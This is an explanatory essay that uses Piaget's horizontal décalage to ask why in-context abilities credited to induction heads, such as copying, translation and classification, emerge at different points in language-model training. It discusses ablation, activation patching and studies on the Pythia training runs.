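# Why in-context abilities credited to induction heads appear at different times in training

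## What horizontal décalage is and how it could occur in a neural network

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It can also copy a pattern from earlier in the text, classify new items after a few labelled examples, and translate a word after a short list of word pairs. Researchers have credited all of these abilities to one small component, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Yet the abilities appear at different points in training, which needs explaining if one mechanism underlies them all.

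Psychologists have seen the same puzzle in children. A child can solve one problem but keeps failing another for a year or more, although both seem to need the same reasoning. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called this horizontal décalage, from the French word for a shift or lag. "Horizontal" distinguishes it from vertical décalage, in which an earlier achievement returns at a higher level, as when a toddler who can find the way around the house learns years later to draw a map of it.

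### The conservation tasks

The standard example is conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. To test conservation of number, an experimenter lays out two matching rows of counters, spreads one row while the child watches, and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Preschool children typically answer that the longer row has more. To test conservation of substance, the experimenter rolls one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage and asks whether both pieces still have the same amount of clay. The weight task uses the same clay, but the experimenter first shows on a balance that the balls weigh the same, then asks whether they still will after one is reshaped. For volume, the child judges whether an object takes up as much room as before, usually by predicting a water level.

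Children pass these tasks in a fairly regular order. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, write that Piaget found no conservation of number before six or seven, of mass (the amount of clay) before eight, or of weight before ten. Piaget (1976), in *Piaget's Theory*, describes the same order with a lump of sugar dissolving in water. Before seven or eight, children think that the water has destroyed the sugar. Around that age they come to believe that it survives as tiny invisible grains without weight or volume. At nine or ten they believe that each grain keeps its weight and that the weights add up to that of the original lump. They do not reason this way about volume until eleven or twelve, when they predict that the water level will stay the same as the sugar dissolves.

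An eight-year-old who passes the substance task can often give good reasons why the amount of clay hasn't changed: the experimenter only rolled the ball, took nothing away, and could roll it back. When asked about the weight of the same two lumps, the same child may say that one is now heavier, although all of those reasons still apply.

This was awkward for Piaget because he explained success by general structures of reasoning. He held that children come to reason with operations, mental actions that have an inverse, as addition has subtraction, and that these operations form integrated systems, or "structured wholes". Such a system concerns the form of an argument, whatever its subject. A child who succeeds with substance but fails with weight therefore seems both to have the system and to lack it. Either some other factor affects whether the child can apply the system, or the system does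 not produce the performance.

Gelman and Baillargeon argue that weak correlations between tasks do not refute Piaget's theory, because his writings describe many abilities that children apply in one context at a time, with long delays between contexts. But they also recognize that if tasks from one stage are only loosely related, researchers can't use any single task to determine which stage a child has reached. In one study they review, 134 of 408 children could put a set of objects in order, but only 41 could restore the order after the experimenter mixed the objects up. Results from a study that followed the same children over time are even harder to explain. Thirteen children passed a test of class inclusion (are there more roses or more flowers?) before they conserved amount, twelve passed it afterwards, and thirteen passed both at the same time. If one ability had always come first,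 the other might simply have been more difficult, but the order varied between children.

### How psychologists explained the lag

Piaget kept the idea of a general cognitive structure and attributed the delay to the objects it is applied to, an explanation usually called the resistance of the material. In *The Horizontal Décalage Hypothesis*, Baucal and Stepanovic write that performance on tasks of the same logical form depends on both the cognitive structure and the content of the task. Piaget thought that knowledge develops through a child's interactions with objects, so the child has to work out a structure again for each new material, which is harder with some materials than others. For instance, an eight-year-old who applies the idea of conserved substance to dissolving sugar must adjust it to invisible particles.

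Smith and colleagues (1985), in *On differentiation*, offer a clue to why weight would resist more than amount. They found that young children have distinct concepts of size and weight, but that the core of their weight concept is felt weight, or how heavy a thing seems in the hand. A child with that concept has some reason to think that a change of shape matters, since a flat lump and a round one can feel different. The resistance account needs evidence of this kind, because it is circular if the only sign that weight resists more is that it comes later.

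The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone attributed the delay to the child's limited capacity for mental effort rather than to the object. In his theory, a child can keep only so many schemes (units of knowledge or action) active at once, and that number grows until adolescence. A task's demand is the number of schemes a child must keep active together to solve it. The child passes when capacity is at least equal to demand, so children pass two tasks with the same logic at different ages whenever one has the higher demand. Robbie Case developed a related account. Chapman and Lindenberger (1989) drew on both, but they studied the form of reasoning that children show when they justify a judgment, and they declined to treat it as a hidden process that causes what children say.

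Pascual-Leone and Johnson (2021), in *Mental Attention, Intelligence, and Consciousness*, illustrate the method with a puzzle. Someone moves a spoonful of wine into a container of water, then a spoonful of the mixture back into the wine. Is there now more wine in the water or more water in the wine? The amounts are equal, because the water in the returning spoonful replaces an equal volume of wine that stayed behind. They count six schemes in the solution and conclude that children cannot solve the problem before early adolescence. However, they count two schemes for one quantity and three for a very similar one, because they assume that the solver has already merged some parts of the first. A different assumption would change both the count and the predicted age.

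Better evidence for the load explanation comes from an experiment that changed the load but not the logic of the task. Children learn to order objects by length about three years before they can order them by weight. In 1975 George Baylor reported a study in which 37 children between five and ten ordered seven sticks by length and seven identical-looking cubes by weight. In another version, the children ordered sticks but could see only two at a time. Both this version and the weight task were much harder than the ordinary length task. Weights also have to be compared two at a time, so much of the lag between length and weight may come from having to remember and combine comparisons, and little of it from anything peculiar to weight.

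Other psychologists doubted that there was a single structure whose uneven use needed explaining. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, argued that many of Piaget's orderings are "measurement sequences". In such a sequence, the later task consists of the earlier one plus something else, so no valid pair of tests could show the reverse order. For example, children learn to add before they learn to multiply, and explaining this requires no theory of mental stages. Brainerd applied the argument to the clay tests. The weight test uses the same materials as the substance test, but the child must also know how a pan balance works. This explains the lag only in versions of the weight test that use a balance, and an experimenter can instead ask which lump is heavier. Even so, it is worth checking whether the later test also measures another ability before explaining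 why a shared ability is slow to spread.

Brainerd's deeper complaint was that Piaget's structures describe tasks. Piaget credited adolescents with a four-element algebraic group because they could solve problems with that form, such as working out where a snail ends up when it crawls along a moving board. Brainerd showed that the number task, which children pass at six or seven, has the same form, because the experimenter can lengthen or shorten each of its two rows. If the same algebra fits a problem children solve at seven and one they solve at thirteen, then seven-year-olds cannot be failing the later problem because they lack the algebra.

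Brainerd cites Robert Siegler for further cases in which one test contains another. John Flavell asked in the 1960s whether each of Piaget's operations has any counterpart in children's actual thinking. Mounoud (1981), in *Cognitive Development*, went further and argued that to understand individual differences, psychologists must reject the hypothesis that children build common formal structures. Gelman and Baillargeon report a result from Daniel Osherson that gives this view some experimental support. Osherson derived theorems from a formal version of Piaget's theory and turned them into two sets of problems, one about lengths and one about classes. Children did about equally well on the two sets overall, but their patterns of errors differed, as one would expect if they used different processes for each set.

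The dispute was hard to settle because nobody could observe the structure separately from the behaviour. Brainerd argued that a real explanation requires a separate measurement of the supposed cause. His example of a theory that meets this requirement concerns salamander embryos, in which an observer can record events in the nervous system as well as the movements they are supposed to produce. Nobody had a separate measurement for the claim that a child fails because the structure is missing. In a neural network, researchers can measure the supposed cause separately and can also remove it.

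### Language models and interventions on them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower its loss. The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and 0.9 gives about 0.11.

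Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Some parts of a layer work on each token's vector alone. Attention heads are the parts that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a score *s* for the current token *i* against each token *j* up to and including it, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

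*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

The head's output is the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ over those tokens, where **v**ⱼ is the information that the head reads from token *j*. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one earlier token, its output is mostly the information from that token. Heads differ in which tokens they score highly and in what they copy from them, and an induction head has one particular combination of the two.

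In in-context learning, a model uses information in the prompt, the text that a user supplies, to make better predictions without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then names a fourth country, a capable model will continue with that country's capital. The model acquires this ability during training.

During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A researcher can test every checkpoint for an ability and record its onset, the first checkpoint at which the ability passes a stated criterion. The researcher can also record the onset of a component, such as the first checkpoint at which some head behaves as an induction head. Both onsets depend on the criteria the researcher chooses. Still, the procedure gives a date for the mechanism that is not inferred from the date of the behaviour. Brainerd found that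 the research on children lacked such a date.

Researchers can use two interventions, ablation and activation patching, to go beyond dating changes in training. In ablation, they disable a component, for example by replacing its output with its average over many texts, and see which abilities suffer. Averages are usually safer replacements than zeros, because later layers have adapted to a typical input and may malfunction without it. A sensible experiment also ablates an equal number of other heads for comparison, since removing enough of any network will damage most of its abilities. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one text, replace an internal state with the state from a run on another text or from another checkpoint, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

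### Three explanations of a lag in a network

Suppose that copying appears early in training and some other ability appears later, and that researchers credit both to the same heads.

One ability may appear later because its task is harder. On this explanation, both abilities use the same heads, and no new component forms between the two. In the later task, the relevant earlier token may be further back, or the heads may have to outweigh a strong bias toward a wrong answer. The heads are strong enough for the easier task at one checkpoint but must strengthen further before they can do the harder one. This is analogous to Piaget's resistant material and Pascual-Leone's mental load. The explanation predicts that ablating the shared heads will damage both abilities, and that making the later task easier will shorten the lag, much as hiding the sticks removed the advantage of length over weight.

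The later ability may instead be a composition of subcircuits, combining the shared heads with other parts that form later, just as the weight test requires both conservation and an understanding of the balance. Ablating the shared heads should again damage both abilities. Unlike in the task-demands case, the missing parts have their own onset between those of the two abilities, and using activation patching to supply their output to an earlier checkpoint should make the later ability appear earlier in training.

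The attribution could also be mistaken, and the later ability could rest on a different mechanism that produces similar behaviour. Osherson's two sets of problems show how misleading behaviour alone can be in such a case. If so, the later ability should survive the removal of the shared heads, and it should still appear in a new model trained in a way that prevents those heads from forming.

| Explanation | If a researcher removes the shared heads | If the shared heads never form | What brings the later ability forward |
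|---|---|---|---|
| Task demands | Both abilities fail | Neither ability arrives | An easier version of the later task |
| Composition of subcircuits | Both abilities fail | Neither ability arrives, though other parts may form | Output of the missing parts, patched in from a later checkpoint |
| Mistaken attribution | The later ability survives | The later ability arrives anyway | Changes to the other mechanism; help for the shared heads does nothing |

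Researchers therefore cannot distinguish task demands from composition by ablation alone. The two also overlap, since a task may be harder because it requires something extra. It is more useful to ask whether the model does this extra work with components that formed only after it first succeeded at the easy task.

An invented example shows what composition implies about timing. A model saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. Copying needs only part A, which forms at step 2,000. Translating needs A together with B, which forms at step 5,000, and C, which forms at step 9,000. If all three parts really are necessary, then

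onset of translating ≥ max(2,000, 5,000, 9,000) = 9,000.

Copying can start at step 2,000, so translation lags it by at least 7,000 steps, however good part A becomes in the meantime. If the output of C from the checkpoint at step 9,000 is patched into the one at step 6,000, translation can succeed 3,000 steps early because A and B are already there. The same patch at step 4,000 should fail because B is still missing. With C supplied throughout, translation could start as early as step 5,000.

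The inequality gives only a lower limit. If translation appears at step 12,000, the parts account for 7,000 steps of the lag, and the other 3,000 may be due to the demands of the task. If translation appears at step 4,000, B and C were not necessary, at least not for the translating the model was doing by then.

A lag can also arise in this invented model without a new part. Suppose both abilities need only A, and A's push toward the correct answer is 2 units at step 2,000 and grows by 1 unit every 1,000 steps. Copying needs a push of 2, so it starts at step 2,000. Translating needs 6, because familiar words compete with the right one, so it starts at step 6,000. A version of the translation task with weaker competitors that needs only 3 would start at step 3,000. Someone who knew only when copying and translating started could not distinguish this model from one in which a second part formed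 at step 6,000.

Real experiments are harder to interpret than the table suggests. A patch can fail because the earlier checkpoint encodes information differently, so its later layers cannot use the state they receive. A successful patch is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. Ablation can also mislead, because when an ability survives the removal of some heads, other heads may have taken over their function.

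Removing heads from a finished model and preventing them from forming are also different experiments, and one can't replace the other because their results can differ. If an ability survives removal but never appears when the heads are prevented from forming, that would suggest the model needed the heads to learn the ability but no longer needs them. If an ability fails on removal but still appears when the heads never form, that would suggest training can produce it in more than one way. Neither pattern fits neatly under any of the three headings.

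### Where the comparison with children is loose

Piaget expected children in different cultures to reach the same achievements in the same order but at different ages, and many readers took a constant order as a sign of maturation. Training steps measure how much text a network has processed, not its maturation, so different text would change when abilities appear and perhaps their order. An ability may appear late simply because it seldom helps the network predict its training text. This cause differs in kind from the three explanations, and it can work through any of them, for example by delaying a part that the later ability needs.

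The same freedom makes the network far easier to study. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network of an older design to predict the next word in sentences such as "Boy who dogs chase feeds cat". As Pascual-Leone and Johnson recount it, the network failed when Elman trained it on short and long sentences together, but succeeded when the short sentences came first. It also succeeded on the full mixture when Elman erased its memory after every three or four words at the start and then let the span grow. Pascual-Leone and Johnson read this as support for a mental capacity that matures separately from learning. That reading is open to doubt, because Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks could learn without any such restricted start. Still, Elman could change the data or the memory while holding the rest fixed, and a second team could check the result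 with similar networks, which no one can do with a child's first ten years.

Testing also differs because children respond to what they think the experimenter means. Young children tend to change their answer when an adult repeats a question, and in the 1970s James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson found that four-year-olds did much better at conservation when a "naughty teddy" appeared to disturb the objects by accident. Testing does not change a network checkpoint, so a researcher can put thousands of questions to the same copy. But results can still depend on how a prompt is worded, and an ability that seems to appear late may have been detectable earlier with different wording.

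## Induction heads and the claim that they serve many abilities

An induction head works with another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose the model has to predict the token that follows "blue cup red pen blue". If the text is repeating itself, the next token is "cup".

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that previous token to the later token's vector. The vector for "cup" then records that "blue" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "blue", with the previous-token information stored at each earlier position. It finds a match at "cup", so it attends there and raises the probability that "cup" comes next.

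The attention score *s*ᵢⱼ is the product of two vectors, a query computed from the current token *i* and a key computed from token *j*. An induction head takes its query from "blue" and its keys from the marks. If the matching key gives a score of 5 and the other four tokens score 0, the head puts *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of its attention on "cup". The identity of "cup" affects only what the head copies, so the circuit can complete pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer model can't build this circuit, because the marks have to be in place before the induction head computes its keys.

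### Identifying an induction head by its behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic first described this circuit in two-layer models. Circuits are much harder to read from the weights of a large model, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by what it does when a sequence of random tokens repeats. The head must attend to the token that induction would predict and make that token more likely. The tokens were random so that ordinary knowledge of language would not help.

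The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. For *n* random tokens followed by a copy of themselves, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives it as

prefix-matching score = 1/(*n* − 1) × Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed from *i* = *n* + 1 to 2*n* − 1,

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight *a*ᵢⱼ. With "blue cup red pen blue cup red pen", *n* is 4, and the formula averages the attention from token 5 to token 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a score of 0.8. Real heads fall anywhere along this scale, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), for example, counts a head as an induction head if its score exceeds 0.3.

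Olsson and colleagues measured the other half, copying, with a copying score that ranges from −1 to 1. It compares how much a head's output directly promotes the token it attends to with how much it promotes the other tokens in the sample.

Neither score depends on how the head works. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit with the same result. In that circuit, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. The post *some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that readers conflate the two definitions and so take the two-step circuit as established in large models, where researchers had only the scores as evidence.

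The simple circuit explains only part of how induction heads behave, even in small models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealized versions. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss from ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that matched one token recovered about 65%, and also matching two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

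### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They wanted to know when these models began to benefit from context, and they considered two ways to measure it. One was to test particular tasks with a few examples in the prompt. They chose the other, which was to compare the loss late in a text with the loss early in it:

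token-loss difference = *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀,

where *L*₅₀ and *L*₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. (They called it the in-context learning score and usually subtracted the other way round.) A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about *e*^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The measure does not depend on a choice of task, but as they acknowledged, it also can't isolate any particular behaviour. Researchers still use it, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), although *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that it is a poor guide to when abstractive abilities emerge.

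In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. In their notes on the small models, they put it somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads or gained much from a longer context.

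The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language would not explain that decline.

The token count at which this happens is not fixed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on how the developer feeds text to the model, and not detectably on the model's size. If each update of the weights uses *B* stretches of text that are *C* tokens long, induction heads form after about

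*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38 tokens.

With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for *B* = 16 and about 407 million for *B* = 512. Onsets from different training runs therefore cannot be compared directly, even when they are measured in tokens.

### The six arguments

Olsson and colleagues used this coincidence and five further arguments to make the case that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large transformers. They graded each argument twice, once as evidence that the heads produce some in-context learning and once as evidence that they produce most of it. They also gave separate grades for attention-only models and models with MLPs, the parts of a layer that work on each token's vector alone.

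| Argument | Small models, attention only (some / most) | Small models with MLPs (some / most) | Large models (some / most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| 2. Changing when the heads can form also moves in-context learning | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| 3. Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | No evidence |
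| 4. Some induction heads also do more abstract things | No evidence | No evidence | Plausibility / plausibility |
| 5. The known circuit should help, and could extend to abstract patterns | Strong / weak | Strong / no evidence | Medium / no evidence |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | No evidence | No evidence | Analogy / analogy |

For the second argument, they altered the architecture so that a head could mix each token's key with the key of the token before it:

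new key of token *j* = *w* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *w*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where the head learns *w*, a number between 0 and 1. This does the job of the previous-token head, so even one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with the change went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the coincidence in time, because the experimenters moved the supposed cause and the effect moved with it. They tried it only at those two sizes, however, and measured the effect with the token-loss difference.

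The ablations are the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 across the small models and their checkpoints, removing one head at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They were less sure about models with MLPs, where removing a head can disturb later neurons that have little to do with the head's normal role. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than model size.

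Some later papers omit this qualification. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarizes the 2022 result as showing that ablation removes most in-context learning, without mentioning that the ablated models were small.

Other researchers have since ablated induction heads in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small number of them from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of having examples. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance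 at predicting synthetic sequences to chance, while removing as many random heads had little effect. These results are strong evidence that induction heads matter in large models, but they do not settle whether the heads perform few-shot learning themselves. Aoyama and colleagues point to later evidence that other heads, called function vector heads, do so instead.

The fifth argument is based on how the circuit works. A head that finds earlier cases and copies what followed them should help more as the text gets longer, because there are more cases to find. In a two-layer attention-only model, Olsson and colleagues could find no other plausible source for the improvement. The sixth argument extends these findings from small models to large ones because their curves look the same, though Olsson and colleagues urge caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

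### Three heads in a large model

Translation and classification first come up in the fourth argument. Olsson and colleagues searched their 40-layer model for heads that passed the tests for an induction head and also did something more sophisticated. They presented three as anecdotal examples.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
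| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the paper's text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Given the Harry Potter paragraph followed by a repeat of its first few sentences, the literal copying head attended to earlier uses of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" and promoted the same words again. It did this throughout the repeated sentences.

The example for the translation head was one sentence about a large temple, written in English, then French, then German. As the model processed the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that meant the same as the next word in the current one. Its attention moved through the earlier sentence roughly in step with the current one but jumped around where the languages ordered their words differently, which a head that attended a fixed distance back would not do.

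However, the head did not always directly raise the probability of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process its output, and judged that the head helped on balance. Its low copying score fits that guess. The experiment therefore shows that the head finds the right place in the source sentence, but it shows much less about how the model then produces the translated word. Nobody removed the head to see whether the translation got worse.

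The pattern-matching head was tested on invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The label was 0 for a month with an animal, 1 for a month with a fruit, 2 for a colour with an animal, and 3 for a colour with a fruit. At each colon, the model had to predict the label from the earlier lines. The head usually attended to an earlier line of the same category and often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than to "grey bird".

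Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to correct positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would put only about a quarter there, so the head was clearly sensitive to the categories. But the 65% figure doesn't measure how often the model labelled lines correctly. As with translation, there was no ablation to show how much the model's answers depended on this head.

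The three examples show that one head can copy random tokens and also follow a more abstract pattern. They don't show how common such heads are, because the researchers were looking for them. *some common confusion about induction heads* also warns against concluding from a head's induction scores that induction is its main job. Given random tokens, a head has almost no other pattern to respond to, so one that does complicated things with ordinary text may fall back on induction. The paper also reports heads in a small version of GPT-2 that depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads. The scores can therefore miss heads that use context and exaggerate the role of induction in heads that score high.

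### How fuzzy matching would connect the three

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads can match by similarity, which would explain how one mechanism could cover all three cases. Literal induction follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The fuzzy version is [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. In the temple sentence, the English "largest" comes before "temple". The German "größte" resembles "largest", so the model predicts "Tempel", which resembles "temple".

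In literal copying, the head matches identical text and copies what followed it exactly. The classification task needs a fuzzy match between "January bird" and "April fish", but the head can copy the label 0 unchanged. In translation, both steps must be fuzzy, because the output is a different word from the one the head attends to. Translation therefore depends more on the rest of the model than classification does, even if the same kind of head takes part in both.

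The rule also has limits. After "dog: chien, cat:", a head that finds the most similar earlier position will attend to the answer for "dog". Copying something like that answer gives "chien", but the correct word is "chat". The earlier example indicates that the next word should be French for an animal, but the model still has to use "cat" to determine which animal.

Olsson and colleagues offered two possible explanations for heads that do both literal and abstract matching. Such a head may carry out a general algorithm that includes literal copying as a special case, just as copying English can be seen as translating English into English. Or it may copy literally when it works directly on tokens and behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, which may represent an English word and its French equivalent in similar ways.

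If the head depends on earlier layers in this way, it could copy long before it could translate. Suppose, in an invented example, that the word "temple" carries a mark recording that "largest" came before it. The head's attention score for "temple" is 6 times the similarity between this mark and the current word, "größte", and twenty other tokens score 0. When the similarity is 0.1, the head puts about 8% of its attention on "temple". If earlier layers later raise the similarity to 0.8, the share rises to about 86%, although nothing in the head has changed. The lag would be due to composition of subcircuits if new parts in the earlier layers produced the similarity. If the similarity was already there and the head only had to become stronger, the lag would be due to task demands.

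Evidence from a newer model makes fuzzy matching more believable. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found some that match words across languages, some that match opposites, and some that match kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". One head matches rhymes in poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. Tracing this attention showed that the shared vowel sound contributed most to it. The head's matching was fuzzy, but its copying was as literal as in ordinary induction.

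That is close to what the classification example needs, but it does not explain how a head helps produce a different word in translation. Luger and colleagues also found that heads in early layers often copy literally while heads in middle layers match more loosely, and that the usual induction score does not track the looser matching. Different tasks may therefore depend mainly on different heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses a separate score for concept induction heads because they attend to the end of a multi-token word instead of the next token.

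### Why the phase change does not date the other abilities

Olsson and colleagues observed translation and classification in a trained model, and they dated the phase change using the token-loss difference averaged over ordinary text. These results don't establish when either ability began. The translation head may have matched words across languages as soon as it formed, or it may have copied literally for most of training and started matching across languages near the end. Both histories would produce the same table of scores and the same jump in the token-loss difference.

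Such a change could easily go unnoticed in the average loss. If one token in 10,000 depended on translation, and the model's loss on those tokens fell by 3, the average loss would fall by only 0.0003. By comparison, the phase change raised the token-loss difference by about 0.25. The paper notes that even the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on a loss curve. The token-loss difference was also about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model, although large models can do far more with a prompt.

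Researchers could estimate when the ability to translate appears by testing it at each checkpoint, but the estimate would be rough for the large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each full-scale one, with the number of training steps doubling between most of them. Most of the full-scale models had one checkpoint after about 2.1 billion tokens and the next after about 4.3 billion, so two abilities that appeared a billion tokens apart could seem to appear at the same time.

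The paper acknowledges other possible explanations for the coincidence. During the phase change, a model may learn a more general ability to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then be one result of that change, and other mechanisms that combine several heads could form at the same time. Large models have more heads available for these other mechanisms, so above some size the mechanisms might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Translation could then begin in the same period of training as copying without depending on induction heads.

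New mechanisms could also form later without changing the token-loss difference. A model's loss at token 50 keeps falling throughout training, so the model has to make harder predictions to keep the same advantage at token 500. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training. In their small six-layer attention-only model, for example, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training. Ablating it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change, but they could not explain what the head did.

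## Repetition and list continuation across repeated training runs

Researchers need many checkpoints to tell when a model gains an ability, and several training runs to tell whether that timing is typical. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models for studies of training, with one run at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

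Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these fifty runs to trace four abilities.

| Task | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string of numbers, then the same string without its last token | The missing token |
| In-context repetition | A text that contains "attention" and later breaks off after "atten" | "tion" |
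| List continuation | A numbered list that breaks off before the next number | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | A sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a coat to" | "Mary" |

An induction head could supply the whole answer in the first two tasks. In a numbered list, it could help find the previous number, but the next number is usually not in the prompt, so another part of the model has to produce it. The last task also needs more than induction. Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that in GPT-2 small, induction heads help detect that "John" has occurred twice, and other heads use this to steer the final "name-mover" heads towards "Mary".

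### How they dated each ability

Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task and counted a model as having the ability if the correct token was its most likely continuation at the final checkpoint. They found the onset by binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle of training and then repeating this on the half that had to contain the change. The search takes at most eight tests, but it works only if a model that has succeeded never fails again, which they checked. They placed the onset halfway between the first success and the checkpoint before it, so a model that failed at step 19,000 and succeeded at step 20,000 would have an onset of 19,500.

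In-context repetition appeared early, even in the smaller models. Models learned to copy a whole string less consistently. All twenty runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some runs with smaller models never did, and runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training. Larger models learned to continue lists earlier than smaller ones. Indirect object identification was often missing from most runs, even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

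Part of the gap between the first two tasks may come from the choice of prompts. "Tion" is a likely continuation of "atten" in any English text, so few other predictions compete with the one the heads support. Knowledge of language helps much less with an arbitrary string of numbers. If a number occurs twice in the string, the model also has to match more than one token to find the right place. Both prompts test literal repetition, so differences in task demands could produce the lag.

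Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter between runs to the models' random starting weights. But van der Wal and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so the scatter could come from either. They also found that runs of the same size reach similar accuracy on standard benchmarks but agree only moderately on individual questions (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A one-prompt test will pick up much of this disagreement.

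### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

Within a single run, the change was sudden. In one model with 410 million parameters, as *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) describes, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two checkpoints. To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one before it, using a form of activation patching:

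1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention weights of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but gave one head the weights recorded from the later checkpoint. The head's output became the sum of *a*′ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ, where the weights *a*′ᵢⱼ come from the later checkpoint and the information **v**ⱼ still comes from the earlier one.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the procedure for each head.
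4. They discarded attention sinks, heads that park their attention on the first token of the text. Many of these ranked high at early checkpoints. The rule was to drop any head whose attention to the first token had grown from every position in the prompt.
5. They kept the 16 heads with the largest effects, which they called causal heads, and patched several of them at once.

After patching, the ability appeared in the earlier checkpoint. In the copying task, patching two heads was enough to recover most of the gain. Before the ability's onset, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, as the two heads in an induction circuit do. Patching more heads had a larger effect in the other tasks too.

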